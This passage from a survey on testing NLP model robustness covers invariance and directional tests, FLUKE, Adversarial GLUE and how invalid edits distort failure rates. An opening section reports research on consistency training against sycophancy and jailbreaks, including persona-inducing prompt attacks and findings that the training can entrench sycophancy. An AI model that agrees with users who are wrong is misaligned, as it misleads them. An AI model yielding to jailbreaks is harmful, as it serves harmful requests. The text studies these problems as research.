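where θ stands for the model's parameters, L rewards correct answers, φ measures how consistent the answers to related prompts are, and λ sets the weight of consistency. They include L to rule out trivial solutions, such as giving the same answer to everything. The function φ can require the output to stay the same or to change in a way that matches the change in the input, so it covers both invariance and directional tests.

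In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user preferred an incorrect answer. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models to respond as they had without the remark. The target response differs from question to question, so a model could not meet this objective by always giving the same answer. The models became less sycophantic, and their accuracy on unmodified exam questions did not fall.

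A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into fulfilling a harmful request. A model that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks, so Irpan and colleagues also measured how often their models answered harmless requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to more attacks, including some that use examples in the prompt to give the model a different persona.

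The sycophancy experiments leave one form of over-stability untested. The user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model could have learned to reject every suggestion. It would score perfectly on avoiding sycophancy and lose no accuracy on questions without a suggestion. To detect this, a tester would need prompts where the user's remark should affect the answer, such as a correction or a relevant new fact.

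Consistency training can also preserve a model's existing faults, because the model's response to the original prompt serves as the target. If that response is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error when the prompt changes. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built to study such faults.

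## How is the expected behaviour decided for each kind of change?

The expected behaviour for the same edit can differ between tasks, and even within one task. Changing a person's name in a tweet about an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. In duplicate-question detection, Ribeiro and colleagues used name changes for two tests with opposite expectations.

The first test replaces a name that appears in both questions. "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?" both became questions about Nicole Perez. The two questions still concern the same person, so the model's answer should stay the same. BERT failed on 11.8% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 9.4%.

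The second test changed the name in only one question of each pair, so the two questions were not duplicates. For example, one pair asked about India's view of Donald Trump and India's view of John Green. BERT failed on 35.1% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 30.1%.

The first test detects over-sensitivity and the second detects over-stability. A model that ignored names completely would always pass the first test, but would fail the second on every pair it had classified as duplicates before the edit.

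When the edit swaps two names, the expected behaviour depends on the verb, because the swap preserves the meaning of "X is dating Y" but changes the meaning of "X is lying to Y". Ribeiro and colleagues tested both kinds of verb, and RoBERTa failed every case, so it wasn't simply treating the order of names as always relevant or never relevant.

### Same meaning and same label

It is tempting to say that the output should stay the same whenever the meaning does. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, distinguish two properties that this rule confuses. An edit is meaning-preserving if x and x′ say the same thing, which we can judge by comparing the two texts. We can only judge whether it is label-preserving once we know the task. An edit can have either property without the other:

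| | The label stays the same | The label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The meaning stays the same** | "Billy beat Tommy" becomes "Tommy was beaten by Billy" in sentiment analysis | "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer" in a task that separates formal from casual writing |
| **The meaning changes** | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" in a tweet whose sentiment the model classifies | "England" becomes "Turkey" in one of two duplicate questions |

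Wang and colleagues discuss the bottom row, where an edit changes the meaning and may or may not change the label. The top right cell, where an edit keeps the meaning but changes the label, is less common because most tasks are about what a text says. It matters whenever the label depends on the wording, as it partly does in named entity recognition. If "Ekeus heads for Baghdad" becomes "Ekeus heads for the Iraqi capital", the destination is the same but there is one fewer name to find.

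Someone building a challenge set who has checked that a paraphrase keeps the meaning still has to check the label. Wang and colleagues note that edits researchers assume will preserve the label often change it.

### Eight edits in five tasks

The next table gives the correct behaviour for eight common edits. The entries apply when the edit changes only one of the two questions in duplicate detection, only the hypothesis in NLI and only the passage in reading comprehension.

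| Edit | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | NLI | Reading comprehension | Named entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable typo | Same: the opinion is still clear | Same: the intended question is unchanged | Same: the intended claim is unchanged | Same, though a copied answer may contain the typo | Same types, though a name may have a new spelling |
| Synonym | Same label, but a strength score may move | Same, if the word fits the context | No general answer: "silent" claims more than "quiet" | Same: the passage gives the same facts | Same, if the edit leaves names alone |
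| Place name | Same: a location is not an opinion | Not duplicates: the questions concern different places | Entailment is usually lost, but the new label may be disputed, as with the two oceans | Depends on whether the question is about the place | New name, same type |
| Negation | No general answer: "not great" is negative, "not terrible" is unclear | Usually not duplicates, but "Is it safe?" and "Isn't it safe?" ask the same thing | If it reverses the whole claim, entailment and contradiction swap and neutral stays | Changes if the answer relied on the negated statement | Same: the names are still there |
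| Irrelevant sentence | Same, if the sentence is neutral | Same: the question is unchanged | Entailment usually becomes neutral, because the premise doesn't support the new claim | Same: the answer is still in the passage | Same for the old names, plus any new ones |
| Added opinion | The score should not move against the opinion | Same: a comment doesn't alter the question | Entailment usually becomes neutral, because the opinion is a new claim | Same, unless the question asks for opinions | Same, if the opinion contains no name |
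| Swapped roles | No general answer: "The crew ignored me" is a complaint, "I ignored the crew" may not be | Depends on the verb: "related to" works both ways, "hurting" does not | Depends on the verb in the same way | Changes if the question asks who did what | Same names in new positions |
| Change of dialect | Same, if the rewrite keeps the attitude | Same: the question is unchanged | Same: the claim is unchanged | Same, though the answer's wording may change | Same, if the rewrite keeps the names |

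The expected behaviour often depends on where the edit is made. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the hypothesis normally changes the label from entailment to neutral, because the hypothesis now makes an extra claim that the premise doesn't support. Adding the sentence to the premise normally leaves the entailment label unchanged, because the premise still contains everything that supported the hypothesis. When Naik and colleagues added a clause to their hypotheses, they avoided changing the label by choosing a clause that is always true.

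The table gives the correct behaviour, which isn't always what models do. When Ribeiro and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to reading passages, BERT's answer changed in 9.8% of cases. The table also doesn't cover what a developer has to deliver. The correct answer to a question stays the same when someone asks it in another dialect, but whether a product must support that dialect depends on its users.

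### What to expect from "not terrible"

Negation in sentiment analysis is an example of a change with no general expected behaviour. Writing that a film was "not terrible" means that it was less bad than a terrible one, but not necessarily that it was good. Early sentiment systems often reversed the sentiment of a negated word. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), later work found that negation often makes positive words negative, but makes negative words less negative rather than positive.

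Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured how negation changes a word's sentiment. They showed people words and phrases in groups of four and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the share of times people chose it as the most positive minus the share of times they chose it as the most negative, so it lies between −1 and 1. Negation lowered the scores of clearly positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of clearly negative words by 0.791.

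For example, "severe" had a score of −0.833. An average negation would bring it to −0.833 + 0.791 = −0.04, which is almost neutral, while reversing the sign would give +0.833. A milder word with a score of −0.4 would end up at about +0.39, which is clearly positive. These are only illustrations, because the effect varies by word and by negator. On average, "will not be" changed the score by 0.41 more than "never" did.

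The direction of the change was much more predictable than the resulting label. Of 265 negated positive phrases, 264 scored noticeably lower than the word alone, and all 71 negated negative phrases scored noticeably higher. A tester who can't say which label "not terrible" should get can still require it to score higher than "terrible". The phrases were short and had no context, so sarcasm and longer sentences could produce more exceptions.

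If the model gives only labels, the tester can accept more than one label as correct, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for "The food is not poor." Both solutions lose some precision, since a model could pass either test while interpreting "not poor" somewhat incorrectly.

### Labelling the edited items again

Another solution is to ask people about each edited item. The team behind *FLUKE* did this for 17 kinds of edit:

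- Spelling, capitalisation and punctuation, such as "fantstic" for "fantastic".
- Word formation, such as "brand-new" for "new".
- Sentence structure: changing active to passive, swapping who did what to whom, and adding a word with "and".
- Word choice and negation. The word changes include synonyms, idioms and invented words.
- Connecting words such as "and" or "after", and added evaluation, as in "She coldly turns her down."
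- Casual style and Singlish, the creole English of Singapore.
- Suspected biases: old-fashioned words, names and cultural items from underrepresented regions, and sentence length.

Negation alone takes five forms. "They were afraid of the robots" can become "not afraid", "afraid of none of the robots", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid". "Not unafraid" almost restores the original meaning, so no single expected behaviour fits all five.

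The team had people check GPT-4o's edits in two stages. In the first, crowdworkers saw the edit instruction and both versions of the text, and judged whether the edit was correct and the result made sense. Four annotators judged each item, and the team dropped edits that the majority rejected. In the second stage, annotators labelled the edited text for the task without seeing its old label, and the majority's choice became the new gold label. For the Singlish items, the team used only annotators from Singapore, because others might not know that "keng siam" means avoiding something, which a reader must know to work out who "he" is in one of the sentences.

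The new labels confirm that the effect of an edit depends on the task. Negation changed the label of 53% of film-review sentences and 41% of dialogues, where the task was to decide whether the last turn contradicts earlier ones. Negating the last turn of a dialogue can leave the label unchanged because that turn often adds something new. If a speaker has said only that she has a dog, both "My dog is asleep" and "My dog is not asleep" are consistent with that.

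Swapping roles changed 33% of the labels in dialogue but 82% in coreference, where the task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "Joe raced against Steven because he thought it would be easy", "he" is Joe, but swapping the names makes "he" Steven. The swap doesn't always change the label. In "The sniper shot the terrorist because he was a bad guy", "he" is probably the terrorist whoever did the shooting.

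In named entity recognition, substituting names from other regions changed every gold label, presumably because the label includes the text of each name as well as its type. If the label contained only types, replacing one person's name with another would usually have left it unchanged. Whether an edit preserves the label can thus depend on how the dataset records its answers.

### Keeping, relabelling or rejecting an edit

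FLUKE also covers two tasks with free-form answers: school maths problems and instructions that a program can check, such as "use 2 bullet points". For these tasks, the team used a simpler check with three possible outcomes. One outcome was to keep both the edit and the old answer, for example when "start" became "commence" in an instruction. Another was to keep the edit but change the answer, as when a request for a résumé with fewer than ten words in capitals became a request for more than ten.

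They rejected an edit if it made the problem unsolvable. In a problem about counting blue birds, GPT-4o had replaced one "blue" with the invented word "sprat", which left it unclear whether to count the sprat birds. Keeping the original total as the expected answer would have penalised a model for responding that the problem couldn't be solved.

One rejection is more debatable. The team rejected an edit that turned an instruction to avoid capital letters into one to avoid both capital letters and punctuation, because the task had become harder. This is a good reason to leave the edit out of a robustness test, since keeping it would have mixed the effect of a harder task with that of different wording. But the new instruction still has a clear standard of success, so the added difficulty does not make the edit invalid. Testers should make such decisions before they see any model's answers,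 because the decisions affect the results.

### How FLUKE scores robustness

For tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, FLUKE's unrobustness score U is the percentage of items on which the model's correctness changes:

U = 100 · (a + b) / N

Here a is the number of items the model got right before the edit and wrong after it, b is the number it got wrong before and right after, and N is the total number of items. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original items right. After the edit, it gets 8 of these wrong and 5 of the other 10 right. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, but U is 13%.

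An early version of *FLUKE* instead used the change in accuracy, with more weight on models that had done well on the originals. By that measure, changes in punctuation had no effect on T5, an older language model, in detecting contradictions in dialogue. In the revised version, U for the same model and edit is 8%. If both versions used the same items, about four in a hundred answers went from right to wrong and another four went from wrong to right.

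If a model gets an answer right only after someone adds a comma, its first answer depended on something irrelevant, and a user can't rely on similar edits to help. This is the best argument for counting newly correct answers as instability, but it is much weaker for edits that make an item clearer. In the early version, BERT did better at finding contradictions after GPT-4o had added or changed connecting words. The team took this as a sign that BERT was bad at inferring the connections without them. That may be true, but it isn't erratic for a model to do better on an easier text.

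U is also hard to interpret when the edit changes the gold label. Negation changes the labels of 53% of the items. A model that called every film review positive would go from right to wrong or from wrong to right on exactly those items, so its U would be 53% even though its output never changed. The score therefore combines over-sensitivity and over-stability. It also doesn't capture errors that a model makes both before and after the edit. Reporting a and b separately, and separating items whose label changed from those whose label didn't, would solve most of these problems.

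A model that ignored negation completely would have a U of 53% on film reviews. The eight real models averaged 19%, so they must have taken account of many of the negations. For contradictions in dialogue, the corresponding figures are 41% and 30%, so the real models came much closer to ignoring the edit, although some of the 30% may come from disputed labels.

### Results across six tasks

The revised version of *FLUKE*, published in March 2026, covers BERT, GPT-2, T5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The table shows the average U for eight of the edits. The last two columns include only the five large language models.

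| Edit | Sentiment | Contradiction | Coreference | Names | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Capitalisation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Names and items from other regions | 6.0 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 25.8 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Active to passive | 6.8 | 6.6 | 26.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Swapped roles | 5.7 | 13.7 | 21.9 | 9.3 | not tested | not tested |
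| Negation | 19.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 7.4 | 23.2 | 12.8 |
| Added evaluation | 14.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 |

Negation had the largest effect in four of the six tasks but was unremarkable in named entity recognition. Capital letters hardly mattered for sentiment but were more important in named entity recognition because they help to identify names. A developer who reused a list of important edits from another task could therefore test the wrong ones.

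GPT-5 had the lowest average U for sentiment, coreference and maths, but not for the other three tasks. Its correctness still changed on 17% of negated film-review sentences and 23% of negated instructions. With about 100 items per test, a result of 17% is compatible with a true rate of 11–25%. Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit GPT-4o had made didn't help overall.

Larger models did not solve the problem of negation either. On the maths problems, the average U of Llama 3.1 was 10.8% with 8 billion parameters, 4.2% with 70 billion and 5.5% with 405 billion. For negation, it was 22%, 17% and 18%.

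The team concludes that models trained to reason are less robust than other large language models on some tasks. In named entity recognition, DeepSeek R1 had the highest average U of all eight models, at 13.0%. But the two reasoning models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, while the other large models ran at the setting that minimises this variation. Since U counts changes in both directions, random variation raises it. Running the unedited items twice would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

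### Four ways to settle an expectation

A tester can settle the expected behaviour with a rule for each type of edit, an expert's judgement, fresh annotation or a written policy for the task. They differ in cost and in the errors they tend to produce:

| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the type of edit | Low, and it works on unlabelled text | Wrong for every item that doesn't fit the rule |
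| Expert judgement | Often a few minutes per item | One person's reading of ambiguous items |
| Fresh annotation | High: several people per item | Disagreement that looks like an effect of the edit |
| Written task policy | Time to write it, then little per item | Consistent labels that don't suit every user |

A rule works well if it is narrow. In duplicate detection, the rule that reversing the order of the two questions never matters has no exceptions. But negation reversed the sentiment in 53% of FLUKE's negated film-review sentences and left it unchanged in 47%, so a rule that assumed either result would have mislabelled about half of them. Adding test cases doesn't fix these errors, because the rule mislabels all similar items in the same way.

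Experts can decide the expected answer for each item individually, as they do when they write contrast sets. An expert who writes both the edit and its label knows the intended answer and may overlook another reading. A second person who labels the item without knowing that answer can catch some of these cases.

Fresh annotation avoids this bias but costs more. Annotation for FLUKE cost €7,233, at €12 an hour. The annotators disagreed fairly often, especially in named entity recognition, where a majority agreed on one label for only 59–67% of the edited items.

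Disagreement between annotators matters because the original labels came from other people. If new annotators would disagree with the original labels on 8% of unedited items, about 8% of labels would appear to change even if the edits had no effect. A tester can measure this disagreement by having the same people label a mix of edited and unedited items. FLUKE included unedited items with known labels, but used them to exclude careless annotators.

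A written policy can settle questions about what the task is, which adding more annotators can't. Two of Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment tests contain such decisions. In "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", only the author's view counts, so the label is negative. In "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it", the present view counts. The five models they tested failed on 30–68% of cases in the first test and 11–42% in the second. Both policies are sensible for judging what a customer thinks, but a company tracking its reputation might also want to know that other people think it is excellent.

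FLUKE's instructions for annotators include a policy on negation. They label "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative because the writer doesn't agree that the film is the ultimate one, though someone else might consider the sentence mild praise. The prompt for the language models only asked for 1 if the text was positive and 0 if it was negative, so a model that answered 1 for such a sentence may have followed a different but reasonable policy. The test is fairest when the model gets the same guidance as the annotators.

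A test can also lack a policy on expected behaviour where it needs one. The early version of *FLUKE* describes a conversation about Elvis Presley in which the last turn was changed to "Googoosh grew up in Tehran". The team considered this inconsistent with the conversation and counted it as an error when BERT and GPT-2 failed to detect the inconsistency. But an abrupt change of subject doesn't necessarily contradict anything, so the right label depends on whether the task is to find contradictions or irrelevant replies.

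### A decision procedure

These methods work best in combination. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what the model should output and what the correct output depends on. Include a policy for known disputes, such as mixed opinions or two sentences that may describe different events. Give the model the same policy if it takes instructions.
2. Describe the edit narrowly, including where it goes. "Change a name" is too vague for duplicate questions, while "change the same name in both questions" is specific enough.
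3. Try to find a counterexample. If the edit can't affect anything that the correct output depends on, use an invariance test.
4. If the correct output can change, use the strictest directional test whose expectation holds for every item.
5. If different items need different expectations, divide the edit into narrower types and go back to step 3. Role swaps, for example, divide into verbs like "is related to", where the order doesn't matter, and verbs like "is hurting", where it does.
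6. If this still leaves exceptions, have at least two people label each edited item without seeing the old label or any model's answer. Include some unedited items to measure how often the labels would differ anyway.
7. Reject items that have no solution. Where several answers are defensible, accept all of them or leave the item out of the score, and report how many items this affects.
8. For large sets that rely on a rule, have people check a random sample. If 5 of 100 sampled items have the wrong expected behaviour, a failure rate of 6% is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

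A tester who follows these steps would handle "not terrible" by splitting negation into negated praise and negated criticism at step 5. If the model outputs a score, the tester would then use a directional test for negated criticism, as in step 4, which requires "not terrible" to score higher than "terrible". If the model outputs only labels, the tester would accept both "neutral" and "positive" at step 7. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", the tester has to choose one in the policy at step 1 or leave the item out.

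## How often do supposedly harmless edits change the correct label?

An invariance test is fair only if the edit preserves the gold label, and a tester who edits thousands of texts by program can't read them all. Human checks by several research groups suggest that between a few per cent and over 40% of such edits change the label, depending on the task and the editing method. Most of these checks concern adversarial examples, which a program selects because they fool a model, so the figures don't apply directly to random typos or synonyms.

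### Human checks of word-substitution attacks

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text until a model's answer becomes wrong. The widely used TextFooler ranks the words by how much they affect the model's prediction and replaces the highest-ranked ones with words that have similar vectors.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether such edits preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether the two texts were "similar", since people may say yes just because few words differ. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another program, were both supposed to preserve meaning and grammar, but their edits averaged 3.28 and 2.70 respectively, and 38% of the edits overall introduced grammatical errors. In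 one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

But a change in meaning doesn't always change the label, so Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people label the sentiment of short reviews, some edited by one of nine attacks. Nobody labelled both versions of the same review. The participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited reviews. They suspected 21.43% of the originals and 60.33% of the edited reviews of having been altered by a computer.

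In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) had three workers label each item in samples of 200 from a duplicate-question task. The majority label matched the gold label for 71.5% of the questions that TextFooler had edited and 85.0% of the unedited questions, so the edits don't explain all of the mismatches.

We can use people's accuracy on the originals to estimate the share v of edits that preserved the label. Suppose a task has two labels and people identify the true label with probability a, for edited and unedited texts alike. Their answers will match the old label on A = v·a + (1 − v)(1 − a) of the edited texts, which gives

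v = (A + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

| Attack and task | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on edited texts (%) | Estimated v (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, duplicate questions (Shao and colleagues) | 85.0 | 71.5 | 81 |
| TextFooler, film reviews (Shao and colleagues) | 88.0 | 84.0 | 95 |
| TextFooler, short reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 88.8 | 85.9 | 96 |
| BAE, short reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 88.8 | 55.4 | 57 |
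| All nine attacks, short reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 88.8 | 71.9 | 78 |

These estimates are rough, because people probably label edited texts less reliably than originals. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study rated the clarity of the edited reviews at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals. Some edits may have made the correct label unclear instead of reversing it.

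### What Adversarial GLUE's annotators rejected

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from the GLUE benchmark. It reports that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. This figure doesn't show how often the edits changed the correct label, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before anyone looked at them. One filter discarded examples that didn't also fool two other models, and another discarded those with more than 15% of their words changed. An example could fail either filter and still have the right label.

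Five annotators labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the dataset only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one. The next table shows the share of these examples that failed this rule, calculated from the losses at each stage. The last column gives the estimated share of unedited examples that would fail it, based on the annotators' accuracy on such examples and assuming that their errors were independent. All figures are percentages.

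| Task | Five word-level attacks | Typos (TextBugger) | Similar words (TextFooler) | Unedited items, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 53 | 22 | 63 | 9 |
| NLI with three labels (MNLI) | 71 | 35 | 78 | 25 |
| NLI with two labels (RTE) | 58 | 26 | 57 | 15 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 70 | 54 | 75 | 15 |
| Duplicate questions | 68 | 45 | 71 | 14 |

The annotators rejected edited examples far more often than one would expect them to reject unedited ones, so the edits clearly damaged some examples. But the 71% rejection rate is not the rate at which labels changed, because on every task more examples were rejected for failing to get four matching votes than because annotators agreed on a different label. Examples with typos were rejected less often than those with word replacements, probably because readers can usually recover the intended word.

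### Edits chosen to fool a model

All the results so far concern edits that an attack selected because they changed a model's answer. This selection favours invalid edits, because if an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, a good model will change its answer and the attack will count as a success. Adversarial GLUE's first filter may have made the problem worse, because an edit that changes the true label is likely to change the answers of several good models.

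Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, provide a direct comparison. They had 43 crowdworkers replace words in 170 film reviews to fool a version of RoBERTa, while trying to preserve the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the model's prediction after each round of changes. Mozes and colleagues also ran several automatic attacks on the same reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of the results:

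| Who or what made the edits | Sentiment preserved when the model was fooled | Sentiment preserved when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |

The edits that failed to fool the model preserved the correct label much more often than those that succeeded, even though both came from the same people and programs. For each failed attempt by a crowdworker, the researchers used the version that had lowered the model's confidence most, so random edits of the same kind might preserve the label even more often.

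*Brittlebench* (2026) has a much lower rate of invalid edits. Its edits appear to come from fixed procedures, with no search for a model's weak points. GPT-5, acting as a judge, found only five changes of meaning in 2,400 samples, or 0.2%. That figure is probably too low. The judge agreed with human experts in 94% of cases, and because it accepted almost every edit, nearly all the disagreements must be over edits that the experts rejected. If the experts' sample was typical, they rejected about 6%.

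### Why edits change the label

One cause is a synonym that doesn't fit the context. Shao and colleagues attribute most of the drop on duplicate questions to imperfect synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Attacks that use a masked language model have a related problem, because the model predicts words that fit the sentence, whatever they mean. Both "good" and "bad" fit in "The film was ___". BAE and CLARE both work this way. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants gave the expected label to only 55.4% of the reviews edited by each.

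An attack also tends to change the words that decide the label, since these usually affect the model's prediction most too. In one review from Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest". Readers still rated the whole review as very negative, presumably because the rest of it was. A question of a dozen words has no such redundancy, which may be why TextFooler changed the correct label more often for duplicate questions than for film reviews.

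An edit can also change the correct label when the input is near a label boundary. Mozes and colleagues rated sentiment from 1 to 5 and treated an average below 3 as negative. Successful attacks by the Genetic program moved the rating by 0.33 on average. A shift of that size can change the label of a review rated 2.8, but not of one rated 1.9.

Finally, people may disagree about the original item's label. The annotators for Adversarial GLUE had passed a qualifying test, but individually they matched the gold labels on only 80.4% of unedited MNLI items and 89.2% of unedited film-review sentences. Someone who checks only the edited items will blame the edits for disagreements that existed before them. FLUKE's new annotation has this weakness.

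### How invalid pairs distort a failure rate

Call a pair of original and edited text valid if both have the same correct label. Let v be the share of valid pairs, r the rate at which a model changes its answer on valid pairs, and c the rate at which it does so on invalid ones. An invariance test counts every change as a failure, so the observed failure rate is

F = v·r + (1 − v)·c

Only r, the rate at which a model changes its answer on valid pairs, measures the fault the test is meant to detect. Suppose v = 0.8, close to the estimate for TextFooler's duplicate questions. A perfect model changes its answer on every invalid pair and on no valid pair, so F = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 20%. An over-stable model that ignores the edit has r = c = 0 and a failure rate of 0%, so it scores better than the perfect model.

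It can also rank two imperfect models in the wrong order:

| Model | r | c | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% |

Model A is better on both kinds of pair, but model B has the lower failure rate.

Knowing v isn't enough to correct the score, because c is usually unknown. Since c must lie between 0 and 1, r lies between (F − (1 − v))/v and F/v. With F = 25% and v = 0.8, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%.

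Even a few invalid pairs can account for many of the failures. Suppose 95% of pairs are valid, and the model changes its answer on 5% of the valid pairs and 90% of the invalid ones. The valid pairs then contribute 4.75 percentage points to the failure rate and the invalid ones 4.5, so almost half of the failures are false alarms. An attack keeps only the edits that change the model's answer, so it can produce a set with many wrong labels even when the editing method rarely changes the correct label.

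A tester with little time for checking should therefore start with the failures. If people judge a share g of them to be real, the true rate is r = F·g/v. With g = 62%, as in the study by Cho and colleagues, F = 20% and v = 0.8, the true rate would be 15.5%. Checking only the failures misses invalid pairs on which the model wrongly kept its answer, so the tester still needs to check a sample of the passes to estimate v.

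Directional tests have the opposite problem. If a test requires a new label but a fifth of the edits leave the correct label unchanged, a perfect model fails on that fifth, while a model that changes its answer after every edit passes the whole test.

### Sampling error

A failure rate is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of cases. For n independent cases and an observed rate p, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. The following intervals use a slightly more accurate formula (Wilson's):

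| Observed failure rate | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2–11.2% | 3.8–6.5% |
| 20% | 13.3–28.9% | 17.6–22.6% |
| 50% | 40.4–59.6% | 46.9–53.1% |

On a test of 100 cases, a model that fails 20 may be no worse than one that fails 15. Ten times as many cases would make the confidence interval for the failure rate about three times narrower.

Larger samples don't remove the error from invalid pairs. With v = 0.8 and 1,000 cases, a perfect model would typically get a confidence interval for its failure rate of about 18–23%. This interval is narrow but excludes the true rate of zero.

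The estimate of v has its own sampling error. If people check 100 pairs and find 80 valid, the true share could be from 71% to 87%. The 71.5% human accuracy on TextFooler's duplicate questions came from 200 items, so its interval is about 65–77%.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but ten edits of the same question are not independent. The tester can count each original text as one unit, or calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole groups of edits, grouped by original text.

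### Human filtering and agreement thresholds

The most direct remedy is to have people label the edited texts and discard the doubtful ones. In Adversarial GLUE, this removed many examples without making the dataset easy. ELECTRA, which the attacks had not targeted, averaged 93.16 on the original GLUE tasks and 41.69 on the filtered adversarial ones. Since most of the remaining examples had the right label, many of ELECTRA's errors must have been real. However, the automatic attacks kept only examples that other models got wrong, so the score doesn't show how often ELECTRA would fail after an ordinary edit.

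A stricter agreement threshold removes more invalid examples, but it also removes valid ones that are hard or ambiguous. If each annotator is right 80.4% of the time, as on MNLI, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least four out of five are right is

5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 + 0.804⁵ ≈ 75%

A rule that requires only three correct votes would keep about 95% of such items. The four-vote rule therefore shifts the test towards easy cases, and a model's failure rate on the remaining items may be lower than its failure rate on the full range of inputs.

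The threshold also raises the agreement measured afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label on 85–92% of the filtered examples, depending on the task. But if at least four of the five annotators agree on every filtered example, this figure should be at least 80% by construction, so an independent check would need new annotators.

Annotators can agree on the label even when an edit makes the text unnatural. One example in the dataset asks which people "have infected your life the most", where the original had "influenced". It is still labelled a duplicate of a question about who has had the greatest influence on your life. The annotators presumably guessed the intended word, but it isn't obvious that a model should do the same.

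### Similarity cut-offs

A filter that takes less work compares the two texts automatically. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and the program rejects the edit if the cosine similarity of the vectors (1 if they point in the same direction) is below a chosen value. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter similarity limits for TextFooler, on both the replaced words and whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. People judged that the resulting edits preserved meaning better, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

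Much of the original success therefore depended on loose limits. Some of the lost attacks may still have been valid, because strict limits also exclude good paraphrases that use different words. Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler had seemed better than GeneticAttack because its limits were looser. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search method was more successful.

Limiting the number of changed words is a poor way to ensure that an edit preserves the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people gave the expected label. Changing even one word can change the correct label, as when "winter's" replaces "summer's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

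A tester can guard against such cases by combining a similarity score with an NLI model. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), which tests language models for stereotypes, keeps a paraphrase only if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7 and an NLI model gives a contradiction score below 0.8 in both directions. People then checked 80 accepted pairs per language and some rejected pairs. Checking the rejected pairs shows how many good paraphrases the limits exclude.

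### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing, and models seem to judge ordinary paraphrases very well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) keeps a paraphrase only if all its judge models accept it, and reports that human judgements matched the pipeline's on 92.4–98.0% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 96.9–98.0% agreement on 1,072 pairs. The two papers may share annotations, since they report the same number of pairs for three datasets and the same agreement for two of them. For the third, a set of school maths problems, the first paper reports 92.4% agreement and the second 97.7%.

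*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* states that its 97% figure isn't agreement between people, and it describes the human check as covering paraphrases that the pipeline had kept. In that case, 97% agreement means that v is about 0.97, but it doesn't show how well the judges spot bad paraphrases. If 97% of the candidates were good to begin with, a judge that accepted everything would get the same figure.

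Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

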